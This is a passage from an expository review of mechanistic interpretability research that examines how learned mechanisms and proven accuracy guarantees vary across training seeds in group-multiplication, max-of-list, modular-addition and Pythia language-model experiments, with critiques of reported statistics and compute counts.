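A permutation rearranges objects, and combining two permutations means doing one after the other. Take three objects in a row, and let s swap the first two positions and t swap the first and third. Applying t to (x, y, z) gives (z, y, x), and applying s to that gives (y, z, x). Applying s first and then t gives (z, x, y), so the order matters, unlike in addition.

A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For s and t:

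$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\rho(s)}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\rho(t)}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\rho(st)}$$

The matrix on the right turns (x, y, z) into (y, z, x), as it should.

All such permutation matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that fixed direction leaves a representation by 2 × 2 matrices that is irreducible, meaning it can't be split any further. The group of permutations of five objects, S₅, has 120 elements and seven irreducible representations. One assigns 1 to every permutation and is useless for computing. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation is what remains of the 5 × 5 permutation matrices after removing their fixed direction, so its matrices are 4 × 4.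 Multiplying it by the sign gives a fourth representation, called standard-sign. The other three have 5 × 5, 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 matrices.

For modular addition, the irreducible representations are essentially the rotations described earlier, one for each frequency.

### Representations that change with the seed

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that would work for any finite group. The first layer turns the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), and the middle layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab). The last layer gives each candidate answer c the score

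$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a permutation matrix, the trace counts the objects that end up where they started. If c is correct, undoing it returns all five objects to their places and the score is 5. Any other candidate leaves at least two objects out of place and scores 3 or less. The standard representation gives the same scores minus 1. For modular addition the score becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

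The main model had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and trained on 40% of the 14,400 possible products in S₅. Of these neurons, 119 used the standard representation, 7 used the sign representation, and 2 were never active. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the standard representation of the product from the neurons, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing.

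A paper on this network alone would have had good evidence for the claim that networks multiply permutations with the sign and standard representations. The researchers then trained networks on seven groups, with four seeds each for this architecture and for a one-layer transformer. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. They concluded that all 56 networks used a version of the proposed algorithm. The representations differed, as the S₅ networks show:

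| Seed | One hidden layer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, one 5 × 5 | sign, standard-sign |
| 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard-sign |
| 3 | sign, standard, the other 5 × 5 | sign, standard |
| 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard |

Only four of these eight networks used exactly the pair found in the main model. Someone who analysed only the first or second transformer would have reported the standard-sign representation instead of the standard one. The number of representations also varied. On addition modulo 113, the networks without attention used 10 to 15 frequencies and the transformers used 3 or 4. A representation counted if its correlation with the output scores exceeded 0.005, a threshold low enough that the longer lists may include frequencies that contribute very little.

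Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 seeds of the first architecture on S₅. Most runs learned the sign and standard representations. Standard-sign and the two 5 × 5 representations were less common, and no run learned the 6 × 6 one, although zero in 50 is compatible with a rate of up to 6%. The researchers called this pattern weak universality because the networks learned algorithms from the same family, but which ones they learned varied between seeds.

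They also varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons and found the same algorithm in every network that generalised. They did not report how many failed to generalise.

### The coset explanation

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture, with 128 runs on S₅ and 100 on the permutations of six objects. They came to a different conclusion, that the neurons test where individual objects end up.

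Suppose a neuron tests whether the product of two permutations moves an object from position 1 to position 5. This happens if the first permutation moves the object to some intermediate position and the second moves it from there to 5. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible intermediate positions. It takes the value of the position where the first permutation puts the object and subtracts the value of the position that the second permutation moves to 5. The result is zero exactly when the two positions are the same.

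The ReLU turns negative results into zero as well, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Both neurons are inactive only if the product moves 1 to 5. When either is active, the last layer raises the scores of permutations that do not make this move. There are 25 pairs of starting and final positions, which is more than enough to identify a permutation.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and a coset is the set formed by combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element. For example, the permutations that move 1 to 5 form a coset of the subgroup of permutations that leave one particular object in place. S₅ has 156 subgroups, and the networks used different mixtures of them depending on the seed.

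Both accounts predict similar output scores. The trace in the matrix account counts the objects that ab and c send to the same place, and each such object corresponds to a coset that contains both permutations. A correlation between scores and traces therefore can't distinguish the two accounts. Stander and colleagues looked for matrix multiplication in the middle layer and found it only for the sign representation, where it amounts to multiplying 1s and −1s. They also found that neurons took nearly constant values on cosets, which the matrix account had not predicted.

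To measure this, they compared how much each neuron's input varied within cosets with how much it varied overall. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, meaning that cosets explained some of the variation. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. This test could hardly have failed, because at this rate a network of 128 neurons has only about one neuron to remove. Stricter thresholds were more informative. At the strictest, the median network lost 42 neurons and kept 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply in many others.

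The two studies also differ on how often networks use the sign representation. Stander and colleagues found at least two neurons for the sign in all 228 of their networks. Chughtai and colleagues list in their tables eight networks trained on permutations of six objects, two of which did not use the sign representation. They had seen some narrow networks drop it late in training, so differences in width or training time may explain the discrepancy.

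Stander and colleagues reported that training took about 8 hours per S₅ network and 100 hours per S₆ network on NVIDIA RTX 2080 GPUs. That comes to about 11,000 hours of training. They did not report the total GPU time, which was lower because several runs could share a GPU.

### Causal tests that another algorithm passes

Stander and colleagues also changed the networks in ways that should have predictable effects if the coset account is right. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then applied the same changes to 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks cannot be using cosets. The table gives mean accuracy over 128 runs:

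| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the tables for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

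Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups. Passing these tests gives the coset account little support, since networks with another algorithm pass too, although failing would have counted against it. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value had seemed to give especially strong evidence because it reduced the loss, which Stander and colleagues had argued the matrix account did not predict. Wu and colleagues explain this reduction without cosets. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and the x/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so the replacement roughly doubles the remaining signal.

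The averages also don't show how individual networks did. A mean of 88% under noise could come from every network losing about 12 points, or from one network in eight failing completely while the rest were unaffected. The second result would suggest that the 128 networks do not all work the same way.

### Guaranteed accuracy for each network

Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. For the standard representation, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space that the matrices only ever exchange with one another. The neurons correspond to pairs of these vectors, and together they give a candidate answer z for the inputs x and y the score

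$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big]$$

Here 𝓑 is the set of vectors and a is another vector that all these neurons share. If z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that changes nothing, and the first factor is the product of b and b′. That product is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but then the ReLU factor is zero. The correct answer therefore avoids the largest penalties, and the researchers proved that it always gets the highest score for the standard representation.

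Any neuron of this form follows a single representation and is constant on cosets, so the formula accounts for both earlier observations. It may also explain a puzzle from the 50 seeds of Chughtai and colleagues, who had wondered why networks preferred standard to standard-sign when the matrices are the same size. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors:

| Representation | Vectors in the smallest set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
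|---|---|---|
| Standard (4 × 4) | 5 | 25 |
| One 5 × 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard-sign (4 × 4) | 10 | 100 |
| The other 5 × 5 | 12 | 144 |
| 6 × 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues report that this order matches how often networks learned each representation. The match is loose in the middle, where Chughtai and colleagues describe three representations as about equally common. The neuron count is also not a strict limit, because some networks with 128 neurons learned the representation whose complete circuit needs 144. The networks in the 50 runs had 128 neurons, far too few for a complete circuit for the 6 × 6 representation, which may be why none of them learned it. But the four transformers trained on S₅ had 512 neurons and did not learn it either, so width may not be the only reason.

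To test the explanation on whole networks, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and used the explanation to prove a lower bound on each one's accuracy. The proof does not involve trying every question, so a high bound shows that the explanation captures most of what matters for accuracy. The actual accuracy of all 100 networks was 100%.

| Test | Share of 100 networks |
|---|---|
| Neurons follow single representations | 100% |
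| Neurons are nearly constant on cosets | 100% |
| The new algorithm fits on inspection | 55% |
| The new algorithm guarantees at least 95% accuracy | 45% |
| The coset explanation guarantees any accuracy above zero | 0% |

The matrix account of Chughtai and colleagues gave no useful guarantee either, because it does not specify how the neurons multiply the matrices.

A guarantee of zero does not refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues had to make choices to turn the informal coset account into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The account also ignores a constant that the networks add to each output score, but the guarantee was still zero when the researchers retrained networks without this constant.

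With 100 runs, the 95% interval for the 45% figure is about 35% to 55%. All the runs used the same training questions, so they show how results vary with the initial weights but not with the choice of data. The program that matches neurons to vectors was unreliable, and the researchers ran it several times per network and kept the result with the highest guarantee. Each guarantee is a proof, so it holds even if it was the best of several attempts. But the share of networks with a strong guarantee depends on the number of attempts, which the paper does not give.

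For other groups, the explanation failed to fit 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on even permutations of five objects.

### Frequency and coverage

A mechanism's frequency is the share of runs in which it appears, while an explanation's coverage is the share of runs for which it holds. A mechanism can be very common and explain little. Sign neurons appeared in every network Stander and colleagues studied, but knowing whether a product is even or odd only narrows 120 candidates to 60. An explanation can also cover networks that use different mechanisms. For example, the formula of Wu and colleagues can describe both a network that uses the standard representation and one that uses the standard-sign representation.

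Coverage also depends on how much is being explained. Among the same 100 networks, coverage was 100% for statements about single neurons and 55% for the complete algorithm. It would be fair to summarize these data as either "all our networks use cosets" or "we understand about half of our networks".

The mean guarantee over the 100 networks was 50.4%, but about half the networks had guarantees near 100% and about half had zero. The standard error was about 5 points, so a paper could have reported "50 ± 5%". Readers would then have thought the explanation half worked in every network, and they might have tried to refine it for all of them. The full distribution showed that the networks to study were those with a guarantee of zero.

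When Wu and colleagues inspected those networks, they found two common faults. In some, the neurons did not share the vector a. These networks had larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. The 55 networks without these faults had a mean guarantee of 91.7%. These figures imply that about ten networks fitted the explanation but had guarantees below 95%, averaging somewhere between 54% and 77%. For those ten, the problem may have been the proof method or the matching program rather than the explanation.

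A mean over only four seeds can hide a similar split. Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 118, kept only the parts of the neurons that their algorithm predicts, and measured the loss. The mean was 0.255, but the separate values in their appendix are 0.002, 0.002, 0.003 and 1.01. The explanation therefore worked well for three networks and left out something important in the fourth, although they count all four as successes.

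A single table can provide both quantities if it has a row for each run, including runs that failed to generalise. One column would list the mechanisms found, and another would give the result of testing the explanation. Readers could also check whether the explanation fails mainly in networks with a particular mechanism, which separate averages cannot show.

### Work since 2025

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the representation and coset accounts. They did so for single neurons, but their complete algorithm fitted only 55 of the 100 S₅ networks. McCracken and colleagues use "approximate cosets" to extend the coset account to modular addition. They expect it to hold for all groups, but have not tested groups between the cyclic and permutation groups.

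Other recent work examines why a given seed ends up with particular representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, from random initial weights, each neuron converges to a single irreducible representation. In commutative groups, the neurons spread evenly over the representations. By contrast, the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained used at most 15 of the 56 frequencies available for addition modulo 113. Researchers still find out which representations a network uses only after training it, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists predicting this as an open problem.

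Larger models also differ from run to run. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies language models trained to follow sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. Some models behaved as if they combined the permutations in stages, and others as if they also used a shortcut based on whether the result is even or odd. Both patterns occurred across architectures, sizes and initial weights. The paper notes that its tests can rule out an algorithm but cannot prove that a model uses it.

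*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), a study of when structure forms during grokking, addresses this weakness with a baseline. It lists its 20 training seeds and applies the same measurements to 200 untrained networks for each task. A structure counts as learned only if, for 500 steps, it stays above both a fixed threshold and the level found in untrained networks.

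## Finding the largest number in a list: 151 seeds and a count of operations

Wu and colleagues proved accuracy guarantees for their permutation networks with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which first tried it on an easier task. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks with different seeds to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They worked out how one of the networks finds the answer and checked the explanation on all 151. They then trained another 604 networks on longer lists or a wider range of numbers.

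Compute is one of the study's results. For each network, the researchers proved a lower bound on its accuracy and counted the operations needed to check the proof. Short proofs gave useful bounds only when they used detailed knowledge of how the network works, so the operation count became a measure of how much the researchers had understood.

### Attending to the largest number and copying it

The networks are transformers with one layer, one attention head and 8,320 parameters. They have no ReLU neurons, so attention does nearly all the work. It gives each number in the list a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If u(t) is the attention score of the number t, the weight of the i-th number in the list is

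$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{u(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{u(t_j)}}$$

Across the 151 networks, the attention score rises by 1.236 on average when a number increases by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.056. Each number therefore gets about 3.4 (e^1.236) times as much attention as a number one lower. In the list 5, 20, 61, 62, a network with this average increase gives 62 about 77% of its attention, 61 about 23%, and the other two almost none.

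The head then copies the numbers it attends to. Each number affects the scores of all 64 possible answers, in proportion to the attention it receives, and mostly raises its own score. In the example, 62 gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 contains only such numbers.

Gross and colleagues found that the network's attention depends little on the order of the list or on its last number, even though the network produces its answer at the last position. When they removed the part of attention that depends on position, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. They also split the table of attention scores, which has a row for every possible last number, into simple patterns. The strongest pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number attended to and hardly depend on the last number, was about 620 times as strong as the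 next.

The hard cases are lists whose two largest numbers are close. In the main model, the correct answer usually leads by at least 7 points when the network attends only to the largest number. A competing number with full attention could shift the scores towards a wrong answer by about 43 points. A competitor one below the maximum gets about a third as much attention, so it can contribute 13 points and might overturn the result, while one three below can contribute only about 1 point.

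### From an explanation to a guaranteed accuracy

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain computation C never gives more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights:

$$C(M) \le \mathrm{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of this architecture}$$

The second part of the proof is a record of running C on one particular network. The researchers write the argument once and reuse it for every seed. Since the record is much longer than the argument, they approximate the proof's length by the number of operations in C.

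The simplest choice of C runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists and counts the correct answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

The "cubic" proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of its fourth power. Suppose a network answers correctly when the list contains 50, two 12s and a final 7, and also when it contains 50, two 30s and a final 7, even with the other numbers in the worst order. Then it must also answer correctly for 12, 30, 50, 7, because attention takes a weighted average, and a mixture of 12 and 30 cannot favour a wrong answer more than the worse of the two does alone. Assuming the worst order loses little accuracy because position hardly matters in these networks.

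The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. They set a gap, such as 3, and assume that every number at least that far below the maximum interferes with the model's answer as much as the worst of them could. Lists with a closer runner-up count as failures, and these make up about 6.9% of lists for the main model. The assumption is workable only because attention falls so steeply as numbers get smaller.

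| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, mean ± standard deviation over 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 ± 0.033 |
| Sub-cubic, without separating out averages | 2²¹ | 0.349 ± 0.080 |

The last two rows differ by one algebraic step. Suppose a network's margin is the sum of two terms that both depend on the same number. The terms are 10 and −10 for one value of that number and −10 and 10 for another, so the sum is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each term separately gets −20. Moving the shared average from one term into the other before taking the worst cases removes this error and doubles the guarantee, with almost no extra computation.

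Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. The brute-force proof treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof treats it as a few small tables with about 2¹⁴ numbers in total.

The best evidence that guarantees reflect the quality of an explanation comes from differences between seeds, which a study of a single network could not have measured. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the table of attention scores with its strongest pattern. In networks where that pattern dominated more, the guarantee was higher, even though the proof was not longer. For one type of proof, a linear fit explained 41% of the variation between the 151 networks. In the four sets of networks trained on other lists, it explained between 22% and 42%.

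### What the operation counts include

To count operations, Gross and colleagues ran their code on "phantom tensors", arrays that track their shape and add up an approximate number of operations for each step. They counted the work of checking a proof but not the work of finding it. For example, when a proof splits a matrix into simple patterns, they counted only the operations needed to check that the split is correct. They also left out the search for suitable gaps, which in its simplest form takes longer than the brute-force proof. Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024) accordingly label the axis "FLOPs to Verify Proof" in *Compact Proofs*, a set of slides on the method. This count is the right measure of an explanation's length but a poor indicator of the study's total compute.

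The paper gives no operation count for training, but the rule of six operations per parameter per token supplies one. Each run used 384,000 lists of four numbers, or 1.54 million tokens:

$$6 \times 8{,}320 \times 1.54 \times 10^6 \approx 8 \times 10^{10}$$

This is about 2³⁶ operations. Checking the cubic proof takes about 2,000 times fewer operations than training the network did.

The brute-force figure is harder to reproduce. Running a network forwards takes about two operations per parameter per token, so one list should take 2 × 8,320 × 4 = 66,560 operations, or about 2¹⁶. All 2²⁴ lists should then take about 2⁴⁰, but the paper reports 2⁴⁷, which is 128 times as many. The same hand count for the other four sets of networks, with 151 seeds each, gives larger gaps:

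| Length of list | Range of numbers | Brute force, as reported | Brute force, by hand | Cubic proof, as reported | Accuracy guaranteed by cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0–63 | 2⁴⁷ | 2⁴⁰ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 ± 0.009 |
| 5 | 0–63 | 2⁵⁴ | 2⁴⁶ | 2²⁶ | 0.941 ± 0.011 |
| 10 | 0–63 | 2⁸⁶ | 2⁷⁷ | 2²⁸ | 0.914 ± 0.021 |
| 10 | 0–127 | 2⁹⁶ | 2⁸⁸ | 2³¹ | 0.882 ± 0.012 |
| 20 | 0–63 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2¹³⁸ | 2²⁹ | 0.884 ± 0.040 |

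All five reported figures fit a count per list of about half a million operations times the square of the list's length. Most of the arithmetic in such a small network grows only in proportion to the length, so no constant factor explains the difference. The counter may have counted some step once per pair of positions. The only explanation in the paper's appendix on counting is that it treats matrix additions and multiplications "in the obvious way". Printing the count for each step on a single list would probably reveal the cause.

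The paper's own formulas also suggest that the brute-force count is inconsistent with the other two. They give the growth in the number of operations for each proof, without constant factors. The reported counts are about ten times the formula for the cubic and sub-cubic proofs, but about a thousand times the formula for brute force. The hand count for brute force is eight times the formula, in line with the other proofs.

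The ranking of the proofs doesn't depend on which count is used, but the size of the saving does. The cubic proof takes 4 million times fewer operations than brute force by the reported counts, and about 33,000 times fewer by the hand count. For the longest lists, brute force is infeasible by either count, while the cubic proof ran in under two minutes.

### One training configuration and one main model

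Gross and colleagues report most of what is needed to repeat the study. They give the optimiser (AdamW), the learning rate (0.001), the weight decay (0.01), the batch size (128), the number of training steps (3,000) and the main model's seed (123). They also publish their code and data. Each run took less than one hour on an ordinary processor, and all the experiments together took less than 1,000 hours.

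They do not explain how they chose the training settings, except that they used lists of four because that was the longest length for which they could run the brute-force proof. The learning rate and weight decay are the software's defaults, so there may have been no search. If they had said whether they searched, readers would know whether the mechanism appeared at the first settings tried or only after some adjustment. The 604 further networks show that the approach carries over to other lists, but they are not a sweep over learning rates or weight decays.

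All 151 networks behaved similarly. By the bound for unseen mechanisms, a different mechanism could still occur in up to 2% of runs at these settings, and the bound does not cover other settings. The researchers would have noticed a different mechanism only if their tests were strict enough. The sub-cubic guarantee is a strict test, because a network whose attention did not rise steeply with the size of the numbers would probably get a guarantee near zero.

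The reported mean and standard deviation are enough to rule out such a network. Among n values, none can be further from the mean than

$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}} \times s$$

Among 151 networks, no value can lie more than 12.2 standard deviations from the mean. Since the mean guarantee was 0.702 and the standard deviation was 0.033, every network must have had a guarantee of about 0.3 or more. In the study by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, many of the guarantees were zero, which the mean did not show.

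The extra seeds also showed that the main model is atypical in some respects. One sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.784 for the main model, but only 0.661 ± 0.035 across all seeds. The main model is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the guarantees followed a bell curve, fewer than one network in a thousand would be that far above it. Before the paper appeared, Gross presented results for a single network in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*. It is probably the same network, since several of its error measurements match. Its cubic guarantee was 98.4%, also about 3.5 standard deviations above the paper's mean of 95.3%, although the proof may have changed in the meantime. Its true accuracy was 99.73%, slightly below average. A paper about this network alone would have made the method look better than it usually is.

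### An error bar that passes 100%

The mean accuracy is 0.9992 ± 0.0015, a range that extends to 1.0007, above the maximum possible accuracy of 1. The NeurIPS checklist warns against symmetric error bars that include impossible values. The paper correctly labels the bar as a standard deviation across seeds, so the number is not wrong. The standard error would be 0.0015/√151 = 0.00012, giving a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about 0.9990 to 0.9994, which stays below 1.

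A standard deviation almost twice the distance from the mean to the ceiling means that the distribution has a long tail of less accurate networks. It doesn't tell readers what the tail looks like. Two very different sets of networks would both give 0.9992 ± 0.0015:

| Invented set | Most networks | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 150 at 99.93% | 1 at 98.1% |
| A weaker group | 124 at 99.99% | 27 at 99.6% |

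In the first set, a researcher would want to know what went wrong in one run. In the second set, nearly a fifth of runs make about forty times as many mistakes as the others, which might point to a second mechanism.

The paper's "eleven-number summary" of the accuracies and guarantees can separate these cases. It includes the minimum, maximum, mean, median, quartiles, and four other percentiles (2.15%, 8.87%, 91.13% and 97.85%). In a bell-shaped distribution, these four percentiles, the quartiles and the median are evenly spaced, about two thirds of a standard deviation apart, so uneven gaps reveal a skew. No percentile can exceed 100%, because each one comes from the observed values.

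Gross and colleagues also give the seed of the network closest to each of these numbers and plot its weights. Few studies of small networks make it this easy for readers to inspect the least accurate network, or train it again, and see whether it works differently.

Such a summary would be even more useful for the longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, accuracy was 0.995 ± 0.015. The researchers could not test every list of these lengths, so they estimated each network's accuracy from a sample. The error bar therefore combines differences between networks with sampling error.

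### 151 seeds for modular addition

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the approach to the constant-attention networks in which Zhong and colleagues had found the Pizza. These networks average the positions of two numbers on a circle and then have to double an angle. Yip and colleagues found that the ReLU neurons do this by approximating the area under a curve:

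$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is proportional to the score the network needs for candidate answer c. Each neuron has its own phase φ and acts as one thin rectangle under the curve. The sum over neurons approximates the integral if the phases are spread around the circle and each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase.

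This explanation gives an upper bound on the error that can be computed in one pass over the neurons, without running every pair of inputs. In the main model, the bound is 48% to 70% of the typical size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. The bound is loose because it does not account for errors from neighbouring rectangles cancelling.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with the same settings, using seed 0 and 150 seeds from the computer's random source, and tested the parts of the explanation separately:

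| Property | Networks |
|---|---|
| Every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and output | 100 of 151 |
| Output phases closely follow twice the input phases at every key frequency | 78 of those 100 |
| Phases are roughly evenly spread | 54 of those 100 |

In another 27 networks, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons failed the first test. Yip and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon appears in most trained networks. That conclusion fits the first property, but only 52% of all 151 networks are known to have the first two, and at most 36% have all three.

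The last test is probably too strict. It requires the average gap between neighbouring phases to exceed the standard deviation of the gaps. Points scattered at random around a circle would fail about half the time, even though they cover the whole circle, because the average and standard deviation of their gaps are almost equal. The main model passes narrowly at the frequency the paper plots, with an average gap of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049.

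The guarantees did better. The actual errors were below 10% in 295 of 358 combinations of network and frequency, and the median bound for those 295 combinations was 40%. But all 358 come from the 100 networks that had passed the first test, so the results do not cover the other 51.

The study also complicates the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza. In the main model, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the output scores and the Pizza formula 86%, although its constant attention is supposed to produce a Pizza. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. This wave raises the score of the correct answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, which is where the Pizza fails. About 84% of neurons across the other seeds had such a wave. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2, against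 0.01 here, so the strength of this correction may depend on the training settings.

Yip and colleagues report that each run took 11 to 12 minutes on one graphics processor and that total compute was less than 1,000 hours. At that rate, the 151 runs would take about 29 hours. Because the total is given only as an upper limit, readers cannot tell how much more time went into analysis or discarded runs.

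### Guarantees, estimates and sampling

Shorter proofs in these studies give weaker guarantees largely because small errors add up in the worst possible way. In the main model of Gross and colleagues, what the strongest patterns leave out of the attention scores can shift a comparison between two numbers by at most 1.85. Computing that figure exactly requires multiplying four matrices. A method that bounds the matrices one after another takes less compute but gives a bound of 97, and proofs that rely on it guarantee an average accuracy of only about 0.32 across the 151 networks.

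The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, considers this problem fatal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to rule out every harmful coincidence between parts of a network, and that proving the absence of structure is often infeasible. ARC prefers estimates that assume such errors are unrelated unless someone has found a connection. For the same networks, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. Unlike a proven bound, such an estimate can exceed the true accuracy.

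In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton proposed that such estimates should be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs with the same compute. Gross and colleagues' proofs were not meant to meet this standard. By the hand count, the operations in one cubic proof would be enough to run the network on about 500 random lists. If the network got all of them right, its accuracy would be at least 99.4% with 95% confidence, compared with the 95.3% that the proof guarantees on average. By the count in Gross and colleagues' paper, the same operations would be enough for only four lists, and sampling would look useless. The unexplained factor of 128 between the two counts therefore matters when comparing proofs with sampling.

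Sampling can't replace the proofs, because it gives no certainty about untested lists and doesn't show how the network finds its answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. The main obstacle is human labour. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have so far written these proofs by hand, which limits them to small networks. The paper explores deriving them from crosscoders, networks trained to split another network's activations into readable features.

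## Small language models: variation from retraining and variation from the analysis

Researchers can retrain a modular addition network hundreds of times and test it on every possible input. They can do neither with a network trained on text, because each training run takes far more compute and nobody can list all possible sentences, so they have to study the network on a sample of text. Their results can therefore vary for two reasons. Another seed would have produced a different network, and another text sample or analysis setting would have produced a different description of the same network. Most studies measure only one of these two sources of variation.

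### The cost of another run

The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia family of language models so that others could study training. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training the 410-million-parameter model takes about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. A processor that trains the modular addition network in a minute would need more than two years to train this model, and about a month to train the smallest Pythia, which has 14 million parameters.

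Few interpretability groups can pay for ten such runs, but they can share them. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds for each. With the original runs, this makes ten runs per size. The researchers published all 45 new runs with 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each, about 7,000 in total. Checkpoints from the same run share a seed, so they are not independent observations.

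The new runs use the same hyperparameters, code and source text as the originals. A new seed changes both the initial weights and how the text is shuffled and cut into training sequences, so a difference between two seeds could come from either. For the 160-million-parameter model, the release also includes three runs that vary only the shuffling and cutting, and three that vary only the initial weights.

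van der Wal and colleagues give the number of training steps (143,000) and the batch size, but no compute total. By the same rule, and taking the sizes in the models' names, the 45 runs took about 1.1 × 10²² operations, of which the nine largest account for 60%. This leaves out evaluation and any discarded runs.

### What stayed the same in fifty runs

van der Wal and colleagues tested the networks on multiple-choice questions and other language tasks throughout training. Average accuracy was similar across seeds of the same size, with two exceptions. The timing was similar as well. Networks began to give better than random answers around step 1,000, and information about grammar and meaning appeared in their activations mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

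Similar accuracy did not mean similar answers. To compare individual answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two networks agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. At the end of training, kappa between a new seed and the original network was about 0.5. If there are four options and both networks choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of questions. Two networks with the same score would give different answers to more than a third of the questions. An interpretability researcher who explains why one network gave a particular answer can't assume that a network trained from another seed would give the same answer.

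Measures of gender bias varied much more between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are unreliable, for example because they have too few questions, and that the networks do not really differ this much. Testing each network on several resampled sets of questions would help settle this.

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size. Their training loss jumped, and their accuracy fell. The researchers flagged a run if its final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten runs of that size. This rule can miss failures because bad runs inflate the standard deviation. If two of ten runs had the same low score and the other eight had the same higher score, the two bad runs would each be only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean.

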